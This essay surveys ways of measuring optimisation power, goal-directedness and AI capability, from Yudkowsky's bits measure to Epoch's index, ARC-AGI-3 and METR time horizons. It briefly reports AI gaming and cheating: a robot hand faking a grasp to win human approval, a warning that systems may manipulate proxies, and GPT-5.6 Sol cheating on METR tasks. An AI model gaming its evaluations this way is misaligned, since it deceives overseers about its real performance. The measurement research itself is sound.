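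A criterion that gives scores needs a different test. Examining the winners reveals much more than checking accuracy on ordinary candidates, which is a poor test. In the example with the rare scoring fault, someone who examined 100 ordinary candidates would miss the fault nine times out of ten. If she instead ran the best-of-1,000 selection 20 times and examined the 20 winners, she would expect about 13 of them to be faulty.

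People who rely on a criterion should test it at the strength of selection they intend to use. They can select from 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, have a slower and more careful judge assess the winners, and check whether true quality is still rising at 1,000. If it is, the criterion is good enough for that much selection on that kind of problem. The result may not hold for stronger selection. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted did extend well beyond their first data, but they warned that it might fail with systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

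The careful judge also has to be able to see the errors that the proxy misses. In a 2017 experiment cited by Gao and colleagues, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. The same people would have kept approving if they had seen more views from the same camera, but a second camera or a sensor in the ball would have shown that the hand wasn't grasping it.

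## Measuring selection power in bits

An engineer who picks the best of 1,000 answers can measure how strongly she selected by counting the answers. Nobody can count the alternatives an architect considered before designing a house, so to measure the architect's selection we have to start from the house.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to do this. We rank all the possible outcomes by the preferences of whoever is selecting, and count how many are at least as good as the one that occurred. The smaller their share, the harder it would have been to do so well by chance. Expressed in bits, this gives

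optimisation power = log₂(N/n)

Selection power in bits is log₂(N/n), where N is the number of possible outcomes and n is the number at least as good as the one reached. Someone who gets the eighth best of 1,000 outcomes scores log₂(1,000/8), or about 7 bits. The best outcome scores about 10 bits and the worst scores 0.

If some outcomes are likelier than others, we use probabilities instead of counting:

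optimisation power = −log₂P

P is the probability of an outcome at least this good when nothing is optimising.

Unlike Ashby's count, this score reflects how good a selection was as well as how large, and it needs no fixed threshold because the outcome sets it. Yudkowsky distinguished the score from intelligence, which he called "efficient cross-domain optimization". He offered the score as an ideal standard and admitted that we can't calculate it exactly for most real problems.

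### Unlikely compared with what?

The score depends heavily on P. Suppose the eight best outcomes are those in which a greenhouse stays warm overnight, and the greenhouse would stay warm on half of all nights even with the heater off. The heater then scores 1 bit instead of 7 when the greenhouse stays warm.

P describes the world without the optimiser, so an optimiser can score highly even when we fully expect its result. If we are sure that a robot will tidy a room, and sure that the room would otherwise have stayed untidy, the robot's score is high. This answers an objection from a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 blog post, that nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything, because they would never be surprised. We can estimate P by experiment, leaving some untidy rooms without a robot and seeing how many become tidy.

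This works only for low scores. A score of 20 bits means P is about one in a million, and nobody can watch millions of untidy rooms. High scores have to come from a theory of what would have happened, so they are only as reliable as that theory.

Removing the optimiser can also be the wrong comparison. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a fairly good Go player with the champion Shin Jinseo secretly ready to take over if the player dies or plays badly. Removing the player would make his side more likely to win, because Shin would take over, so the player appears to be optimising for defeat. We could instead compare him with someone who plays random moves and has no champion in reserve. That gives a sensible answer, but we must already have decided which part of the scene is the optimiser.

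The score also has a ceiling that depends on the problem. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads on its next toss. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a vast power station around a star to help it check that the coin is gone. Since the coin had a 50% chance of landing tails anyway, the AI scores at most about 1 bit. So even a correctly calculated low score doesn't show that a system is weak.

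### Whose preferences?

Every outcome is the best under some ranking. If 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence, we could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit that mind with 30 bits of selection power.

Yudkowsky answered that a claim about preferences has to make our description of events shorter. Stating this mind's goal takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses, so the claim doesn't shorten the description. Suppose instead that the tosses matched the first 30 binary digits of pi. We could state that goal in a few words and also use it to predict the next toss. In general, he would use some of the evidence to infer what a mind wants and how powerful it is, then check whether these guesses predict the rest.

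A simpler explanation may still be better. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. Talk of goals is useful when we can predict the result but not the steps. If we release a homing pigeon in one unfamiliar place after another, we can't predict its route, but we can predict that it will end up in its loft.

Yudkowsky also imagined a switch that will either save or destroy the world. Forcing it into the right position removes 1 bit of uncertainty, and thermodynamics requires a matching increase in disorder elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. We call this optimisation because we care about the switch and not the photon. A commenter asked whether another mind might see the agent as a photon-maker that hit the switch by accident. That view predicts that the agent would use a torch if we offered it one, so if it still reaches for the switch, it probably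 wasn't after photons.

### Luck and degrees of success

A single high score may be luck, as when someone calls twenty coin tosses correctly. Because the score is never negative, even people who choose blindly average more than zero, about 1.4 bits with 1,000 equally likely outcomes.

Repeating a task helps show whether a result was luck, but a few runs may not be enough to measure a power that varies. In an example from the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a machine works three times on a puzzle with eight possible states. It reaches the best state once and the second best twice, scoring 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 bits, or 2.3 bits per run. The machine might reach the best state 40% of the time, or it might nearly always reach it and have been unlucky twice. Many achievements we would like to measure, such as winning a war, happen only once.

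Another commenter compared the score with a common error in statistics, which is to consider only how likely a result would be by chance. To decide whether something is optimising, we also need to know how likely the result would be with an optimiser at work. If we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 times.

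Ranking also loses information about how good an outcome is. Suppose three equally likely jobs pay £20,000, £21,000 and £60,000 a year. Getting the second-best job scores 0.58 bits, and would score the same if that job paid £59,000.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this with utilities, numbers for how much someone values each outcome. It measures every utility from the worst outcome, then calculates the share of the average benefit that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. If we take salary as utility, the three jobs are £0, £1,000 and £40,000 above the worst. The best job accounts for 40/41 of the total, so getting it scores only 0.04 bits. Adding a job that nobody will ever be offered, in which the worker pays the employer £1 million a year, raises that score to 1.55 bits. The post recognized that an impossible outcome could change the score, but predicted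 that the score would fall.

A defender of ranks can reply that the size of the difference between outcomes matters only when someone has to choose between gambles. To decide whether a 70% chance of a good job beats a 60% chance of a better one, we need to know how much better the second job is. Natural selection involves no such calculation, and a ranking is enough to tell whether it has produced an improvement.

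### Adding up the bits

Optimisation power can add up from step to step, like the bits that identified Ashby's playing card, provided that we measure each step against the options left by the previous one.

The sum fails when the steps depend on each other. A chess player who sacrifices her queen to win three moves later makes her position look worse, so the sacrifice scores almost nothing on its own, though she couldn't have won without it.

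Scoring partners separately causes a similar problem. Suppose two people open a safe by turning their keys together, and without them it would have opened with probability 1/1,024. If both keys are needed, removing either person returns the probability to 1/1,024, so each person scores 10 bits, and their scores add up to 20 bits for a 10-bit result. If either key is enough, removing one person changes nothing, so each scores 0 bits. We can still score the pair as a single optimiser, but we can't always divide that score between them.

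A machine that solves an eight-state puzzle twice has made 6 bits of selection, but is no more powerful than after solving it once. We should average the bits over the runs to measure its power, and add them up to measure the work it has done, as Ashby did with his thermostat.

### What the search cost

The score does not depend on time, energy or the number of attempts. In *How to measure optimisation power*, an online discussion, one participant replied that the score already reflects resource use, because a system that runs out of memory before reaching an answer achieves nothing. That argument covers only systems that fail. Two systems that reach the same answer get the same score, even if one takes a second and the other takes a century.

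A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* suggested measuring bits per second. Another replied that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold wouldn't make it intelligent. Bits per attempt has a similar flaw, because it changes with the length of the search. The best result of a blind search scores roughly 10 bits after 1,000 attempts and roughly 20 after a million, so the same method looks 500 times less efficient in the longer run. It would be fairer to subtract the bits blind search would have scored with the same number of attempts. A system that scores 30 bits after 1,000 attempts has then beaten blind search by about 20 bits.

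The number of bits also doesn't measure how difficult a task is. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Toby compared two tasks that each require producing a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, which leaves only two solutions and so requires 9,999,999 bits of selection. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song as an MP3 file. This task has far more solutions and so requires fewer bits, but it seems much harder.

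Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because we think of a short program that does it. If we had to try random strings and learned only whether each was right, the first task would indeed be harder. He thought people are impressed by something more complicated than optimisation power. We admire the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue for writing it once, but the machine has to select moves again in every game. Ashby's amplification factor also depends on this difference between designing a machine once and having it select repeatedly.

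### Flint's alternative: does it recover?

Measuring selection power by the improbability of an outcome can make ordinary objects look powerful. Daniel Filan pointed out that a bottle cap keeps an enormous number of water molecules in a small space, where they would be very unlikely to stay without it. He also asked whether a man's liver is optimising his income, since he couldn't earn money without it.

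In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if it is disturbed along the way.

His example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. But the basin has limits, and if the estimate is changed to −1, the program settles on −1.414.

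The bottle cap fails this test because a molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return. A satellite also fails, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. A tree passes because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask which part of the tree does the optimising. He likewise treats the liver as a necessary part of a larger optimising system, made up of the man and his economy.

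This is close to Ashby's idea of a goal as a region to which a system returns. A ball in a valley is a weak optimising system. Adding a robot programmed to move the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It also makes the system easier to redirect, since a tiny change to the program could make the robot carry the ball uphill.

Flint's test handles luck well, because a lucky result won't survive repeated disturbances. It also seems to handle the Go player correctly, at least against a weaker opponent, since he can recover from a setback on the board. But Flint describes a system by several properties rather than a single number: how many kinds of disturbance it survives and how large they can be, how clearly we can separate the optimiser from what it optimises, and how easily we can change its target. If one system survives heat and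 another survives damage to its wiring, we can't tell from his account which is better.

### Why reasonable requirements conflict

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* had hoped for a measure that uses the sizes of preferences but doesn't depend on their units. Its sequel wrote down what such a measure should do. Let p be the probabilities of outcomes by default, q their probabilities after some action, and u the utility of each outcome. E_p(u) and E_q(u) are the average utilities under p and q. The main requirements are:

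1. Small changes in p, q or u never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the score unchanged.
3. An action that leaves average utility unchanged scores zero.
4. An action with higher average utility gets a higher score.
5. If a coin decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores.

Each sounds harmless, but together they leave little room for a new idea. By requirement 5, we can give each outcome x a score f(x), and the score of an action is the average of f under q. By requirement 4, f must rank all gambles exactly as u does. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that this is possible only if f(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a is positive. By requirement 3, the average of f under p must be zero, so b = −a·E_p(u). Therefore

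score = a × [E_q(u) − E_p(u)]

Requirement 2 then forces *a* to adjust to the units, for instance by dividing by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. The score is just the gain in average utility, in different units. We can't rule out that some other choice of *a* would tell us more, but nobody in this discussion found one.

Yudkowsky's measure breaks requirement 3 because blind choosers score above zero on average. It also breaks requirement 4. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives an even chance of the best or the worst.

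| Action | Average utility | Average optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Best or worst, with equal chances | 2 | 0.79 bits |

The worse action gets the higher score because the best outcome is worth 1.58 bits, and half of that is more than 0.58.

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up requirement 5. His score is the smallest change in the default probabilities, measured by KL divergence, that would produce at least as much average utility. A machine that raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% scores 0.74 bits. If we toss a coin to decide whether to turn the machine on, the chance of success is 70%, which scores only 0.13 bits, much less than half of 0.74. A machine that always succeeds scores infinity, even if the default chance of success is 50%. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, as researchers do for best-of-n, avoids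 this. Certain success then scores 1 bit, which agrees with Yudkowsky's measure.

To choose between two actions, we should compare their average utility, because bits can mislead us badly, as the table shows. Bits are more useful for judging how surprising a result would be if nothing had aimed at it.

### Do its choices fit a goal?

We can also measure how well a goal explains a system's choices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to something when this helps us predict its behaviour.

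In their example, a mouse can go left or right, there is cheese on one side, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. For each possible rate of success, they construct a model that gets the cheese at that rate and is otherwise as random as possible. They pick the model that best predicts the mouse, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

goal-directedness = average log₂(probability the model gave to the mouse's choice) − log₂(1/2)

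The best model assigns the cheese a probability of 80%, so the score is −0.72 + 1, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable, though we could give such scores a minus sign.

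If we don't know the goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the one that best predicts the behaviour. This brings back the problem that every outcome is best under some ranking. Anything that behaves predictably is perfectly goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about chosen variables, such as where the mouse ends up, and leaving out its movements. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little.

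The researchers tested the measure in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. Scores fell as they made the agent's moves more random. Scores also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. However, the score stayed high when they used the measure to search for a goal that fit the agent's behavior instead of specifying one. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the area, so its behavior fit the narrower goal of reaching only that part.

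A capable system may not use all of its ability on a task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much a model uses by comparing what it achieves with what its measured abilities should allow. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance. Suppose a model's abilities should let it build a tower 10 blocks high, while random moves would produce a tower of 2. If it builds a tower of 6, it scores (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

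Behaviour may also be a poor guide when a system has false beliefs. A mouse that runs to where the cheese was yesterday looks aimless if we know only where the cheese is today. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore also examines an agent's internal representations, to judge its actions by what it believes.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, whether it relies on behaviour or on internal mechanisms. This is right to the extent that someone has to choose the variables and the possible goals, but once these are stated, anyone can repeat the calculation and check whether the goal predicts what the system does next. Ashby's count of bits depends on the observer in the same way.

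### How much did the machine add?

Another approach measures what a machine contributes to a person's work. Fulbright (2022), in *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation*, describes an augmentation factor:

augmentation factor = work done by the machine / work done by the person

The factor is 0 for someone working alone and above 1, with no upper limit, when the machine does more work than the person. Work here means changes in the structure of information, which Fulbright admits are difficult or even impossible to measure. He calls such measures useless in practice.

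Better measurements wouldn't fix the ratio. Suppose we count work in bits of selection, and people supply 12 of the 6,644 bits in Ashby's economic plan by setting three limits. The factor is 6,632/12, or about 550. If they set only one limit and leave the others to the machine, they supply 4 bits and the factor rises to 1,660. They have given up most of their say, and the plan may be worse for them, but they appear three times as augmented. If they supply nothing, we have to divide by zero, and, as An observes, there is no human left to augment.

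A better question is how much more people achieve with help than without it. Fulbright tested this with 46 students, who had ten minutes to think of ways to stop broken clay targets from damaging the grass at a shooting range. Some worked unaided, and others received five or ten general hints, such as "use a disposable object". Fulbright counted redesigned targets as the desired solutions and reported that the hints increased "cognitive accuracy", the tendency to produce such solutions, by 74%.

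But he had chosen both the solutions he wanted and the hints that would steer students towards them. The experiment measured how well the hints led students to his solutions, not whether students solved the problem better. A student who invented a different but excellent way to clean the field would have lowered the score.

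## Whether one number can rank intelligence across tasks

In *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby got his "I.Q of a million" by multiplying the average IQ of 100 by 10,000, the factor by which machinery had increased a workman's horsepower. We can multiply horsepower because zero horsepower means no power, but the IQ scale has no zero point that means no intelligence.

To make an IQ scale, testers give the same questions to a large sample of people, rank the results, and convert each person's rank into a number on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 has done better than about 98% of people, but we can't tell from this how much more they can do.

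The testers could have chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 instead. Someone with an IQ of 140 would then score 767, and someone with an IQ of 70 would score 300. The higher score is twice the lower on the usual scale but 2.6 times the lower on the new one, though neither person has changed. Multiplying the average person's score by 10,000 puts Ashby's user 66,660 standard deviations above average on the usual scale, but only 49,995 on the new one. Neither figure means anything, because nobody in any population could be that far above average. On a normal curve, only about one person in 76 billion would reach even an IQ of 200.

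Early testers divided a child's mental age by its actual age and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 200. By that method, Ashby's user, if twenty years old, would have a mental age of 200,000.

To compare machines with people, we need a number based on what each can do rather than its rank within a population. Bits can measure success at a single task, but to rank general intelligence, we must also decide which tasks count and how much.

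### Adding up every possible environment

The most ambitious approach is to count all tasks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed psychologists' definitions into the single statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned it into a formula.

In their framework, an agent acts, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward. For example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. An agent that learns from the results will also do well with biased coins.

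The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe, provided that its total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward we should expect the agent to get in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine.
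- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 10, but it also fits the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58 next. Testers mark 58 wrong because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

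The formula gives a low score to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because it could only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher because it can learn a little in many environments. This ranking seems right if we want to measure breadth.

However, the weights also mean that most of what people care about barely affects the score. Suppose the shortest description of a hospital takes a million bits. Running the hospital perfectly would add at most 2^(−1,000,000) to an agent's score, while a coin-guessing game that takes 30 bits to describe could add nearly a billionth. A general learner plausibly couldn't learn to run a hospital without skills that would also raise its score in simpler environments, but a specialised system could run one superbly and still score as badly as Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter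 weren't sure that a person would score very highly, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

### A score nobody can calculate

No program can calculate K for every environment. To find the shortest description, we would have to run all the shorter programs, but some of these never finish, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test difficult to build.

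Legg and Hutter replied that a definition doesn't have to be a test. No finite set of tests can establish that an endless sequence is random, but it would be unwise to define randomness as passing a particular set, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passes every test in it. This is a good reply if our approximations are converging on a definite answer.

The choice of reference machine makes it doubtful that one number can rank intelligence across tasks. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, although switching languages adds at most the fixed length of a translation program. An extra 100 bits hardly matters for a large computer file, but it changes an environment's weight in the formula for universal intelligence by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

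Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They imagined an environment in which an agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it gets the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets nothing. One reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001 on that machine, depending on its first move. They also proved that for any behaviour a program can carry out, including doing nothing, some machine puts its score as close as we like to the maximum. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had co-authored, is entirely subjective.

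Nobody has found a satisfactory rule for excluding such contrived machines. One suggested rule accepts only machines that can simulate an ordinary machine, and be simulated by it, with a short program, but someone then has to decide which machine is ordinary. The rule also excludes less than it seems to. One of Leike and Hutter's rigged machines, which favours a chosen behaviour unless its expected reward falls below 0.001, needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

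*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to weight those environments. Some weighting is unavoidable, though, because if all possible problems counted equally, no method of solving them would do better overall than any other.

### Why no method is best at everything

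Wolpert and Macready proved this for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). In a simple example, three boxes stand in a row, and each either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Anna and Ben each open the left box and then one other. Anna expects neighbouring boxes to be alike, so she opens the middle box next if the left one has a prize, and the right box if it doesn't. Ben expects neighbours to differ and does the opposite.

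| Left, middle, right | Anna's prizes | Ben's prizes |
|---|---|---|
| empty, empty, empty | 0 | 0 |
| empty, empty, prize | 1 | 0 |
| empty, prize, empty | 0 | 1 |
| empty, prize, prize | 1 | 1 |
| prize, empty, empty | 1 | 1 |
| prize, empty, prize | 1 | 2 |
| prize, prize, empty | 2 | 1 |
| prize, prize, prize | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

Anna does better on two arrangements and Ben on two others, and both average one prize. Wolpert and Macready proved that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, if we compare them after they have examined the same number of different places. If we want the highest point in a landscape, climbing hills works no better than descending them, averaged over all possible landscapes. This fits Ashby's view that selection needs information, because across all eight arrangements, opening one box gives no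 information about the others.

The usual reply is that some problems occur more often in the world than others. Suppose "empty, empty, prize" and "prize, prize, empty" are each twice as likely as any other arrangement. Anna then averages 1.1 prizes and Ben 0.9.

Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods perform equally on a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the boxes in any of those problems always gives a problem in the set. For example, Anna and Ben tie if we know only that there is exactly one prize, since it could be anywhere. Such sets are rare, making up 15 of the 255 possible sets of problems with three boxes and only about one in 68 million with five. Igel and Toussaint think the problems we meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set.

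But Wolpert (2020) pointed out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that knowing problems are unevenly distributed isn't enough to know which method will do best on them. If prizes tended to alternate with empty boxes, for example, Ben would win. To justify a method, we need a reason to think it suits the problems we will meet.

Wolpert applied this to science. One scientist tests several theories on new data and keeps the one that predicts best, while another keeps the one that predicts worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the second does as well as the first on cases neither has seen. We prefer the first scientist's method because of an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state precisely.

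Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, offer evidence for one such assumption, that real data tend to have short descriptions. If we generated data by tossing coins, we could expect to shorten at most one file in 512 by ten bits, whereas real datasets usually shrink a great deal. Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. When they rearranged tables of figures, such as records of airline delays, into images, networks designed for vision still learned from them. Untrained language models also preferred simple sequences of numbers.

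This is good evidence that one learning method can work well across much of our world, as today's language models do. The evidence covers only the data we have collected so far, and we need something like Occam's razor to extend it to the rest. Wolpert would say that this assumes a particular distribution of problems, which is true, but we have reason to believe in that distribution. The evidence doesn't settle which of two good learners is better. If one has a slight advantage in mathematics and the other in medicine, both may be exploiting the same general simplicity of the world.

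### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argued that adding up skills is the wrong way to measure intelligence, because engineers can raise skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. His extreme example is a table that stores past situations and returns the best response to the most similar one. Given unlimited recorded play, it could master any video game, though we would hardly call it intelligent. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

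Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new situations differ from those it trained on. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) summarizes this as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire it.

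If two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is 100 times as efficient. But if the first had already spent years playing a similar game, we would have to count some of that experience too, and it is unclear how many games of chess it equals. As a practical solution, Chollet tests systems on puzzles that require only the knowledge people are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects, purposes, small numbers and shapes. His measure also depends on which tasks we choose and how much we value each, and he proposes human tasks as the reference for AI.

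The mathematical version of Chollet's idea has the same weakness as universal intelligence. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, examined the term for how much a task demands beyond its training. The term is the length of the shortest program that turns the best solution for the training cases into a solution for the new ones, divided by the length of the shortest program that produces the new solution from scratch. If these lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the ratio is 0.01, so the task demands almost nothing new. In a programming language that makes both programs a million bits longer, the ratio is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1, and the same task appears almost entirely new. Gurevich added that no program can compute these lengths or even approximate them within a fixed error. He thought Chollet's idea could do without the mathematics. This seems right, since the puzzles are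 useful whether or not anyone can evaluate the formula.

Learning efficiency is worth measuring, but it differs from present skill, and the same system could rank first on one and last on the other. A language model that has read far more than any person could may be an inefficient learner and still be the best adviser available. Someone choosing an adviser cares about its present skill, but learning efficiency matters more to someone wondering how it will cope with a new disease or a new kind of law.

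### What human test scores have in common

Psychologists arrived at a single number differently, by comparing people's scores on mental tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look different. He attributed this to a general ability, which he called *g*. Gurevich quotes the psychologist Richard Haier, who calls this the most replicated finding in psychology.

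Factor analysis and related methods use a few underlying numbers to account for many test scores. Suppose a large group of people take ten tests, and the correlation between every pair of tests is 0.4. The best single combination of the scores then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10, or 46%, of the variation in all ten. For real sets of mental tests, the figure is usually about 40% to 50%. So *g* is easily the most informative single number, but it leaves out more than half of the variation, which includes people's particular strengths and weaknesses and measurement error.

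Such a combination always exists when all the correlations are positive, so finding one isn't further evidence of a single ability in the brain. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) proposed that abilities correlate because improving one helps improve others. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out the meanings of new words.

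We can see how strong this effect might be with two abilities that start out unrelated:

final vocabulary = talent for words + ½ × final reasoning

final reasoning = talent for logic + ½ × final vocabulary

If the two talents vary equally and are independent, the final abilities correlate at 0.8. A tester would find a strong general factor, although nothing in the child corresponds to it. The theories make different predictions about teaching the child more words. Her reasoning should improve if abilities support one another, but a common cause gives no reason to expect this.

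Both theories allow *g* to predict school results, so psychologists can use it without settling the dispute. The dispute matters more if we want to extend the scale to machines, since a machine's abilities may not develop together as a child's do. Chollet compares *g* with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a set of athletic tests would produce a general factor too, but even a very fit person could not survive on the surface of Venus.

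### One factor in AI benchmarks

Language models show an even stronger general factor than people do. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of publicly available models on standard benchmarks. One component accounted for about 80% of the variation, and adding two more, which mainly reflected mathematics and programming, raised this to about 97%.

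In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) preferred three factors to explain how 29 models performed on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. These results are compatible, because a strong general factor doesn't rule out narrower ones. Many psychologists also arrange human abilities in a hierarchy with *g* at the top.

The 80% figure may overstate how well one number ranks similar models. If we tested everyone between the ages of 4 and 18 on reading, drawing and running, the scores would correlate strongly, mostly because older children are better at all three. AI models differ even more in the data and computing power used to train them. Suppose scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, but progress from year to year raises both together and adds four times as much variance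 to each as the differences within a year. If we pool the years, the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8, and one factor accounts for 90% of the variance. Among models from a single year, one factor accounts for only 50%, no more than either benchmark would alone.

The size of the general factor therefore depends on which models we include, just as the size of a selection depends on its reference set. A single number is very useful for separating new models from old ones, but much less useful for choosing between two of this year's best.

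Even when one factor explains 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, predicting a score from that factor alone still leaves a typical error of √0.2, or about 0.45, of the original standard deviation.

The research group Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index on the assumption that one number is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope *a*, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases:

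expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with a capability of 167 should score about 85%. Because many models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks, Epoch can estimate all these numbers together and compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. This is useful because old benchmarks become too easy for new models.

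Only the difference between C and D affects the expected score, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all expected scores unchanged. Epoch chose the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its page on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) lists that model at 167. The 17-point gap helps predict scores, but calling GPT-6 Astra 11% more capable than GPT-5 would be a mistake because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Ashby made the same mistake when he multiplied IQ.

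In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch also found a pattern that the single number leaves out. Some models do better at tasks that require a series of actions, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their general level would suggest. Epoch named this pattern after the Claude models, which showed it most clearly. It matters to a hospital that wants help reading scans, even if the general factor explains most of the variation.

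### The same model with several scores

All these methods assume that a model has a definite score on each task, but the score can depend heavily on how the testers run the task. ARC-AGI-3, a test developed from Chollet's puzzles, puts a system into unfamiliar environments that people can solve. A program called a harness connects the model to the test, for instance by passing it observations and recording its actions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with a harness that used features its developer, OpenAI, had designed to manage which information stays available to the model.

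The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models because the standard harness doesn't favour any developer. That is sensible, but 99.9% is also a genuine score. A person may do a long calculation badly in her head and perfectly with a notepad, and a customer who can buy the notepad will care more about the second result. If engineers had built knowledge of these puzzles into a harness, however, we would have to count that as prior knowledge under Chollet's measure.

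METR's time horizon raises a different problem, because the result can depend heavily on how attempts are scored. It measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes on half its attempts. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, and had already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

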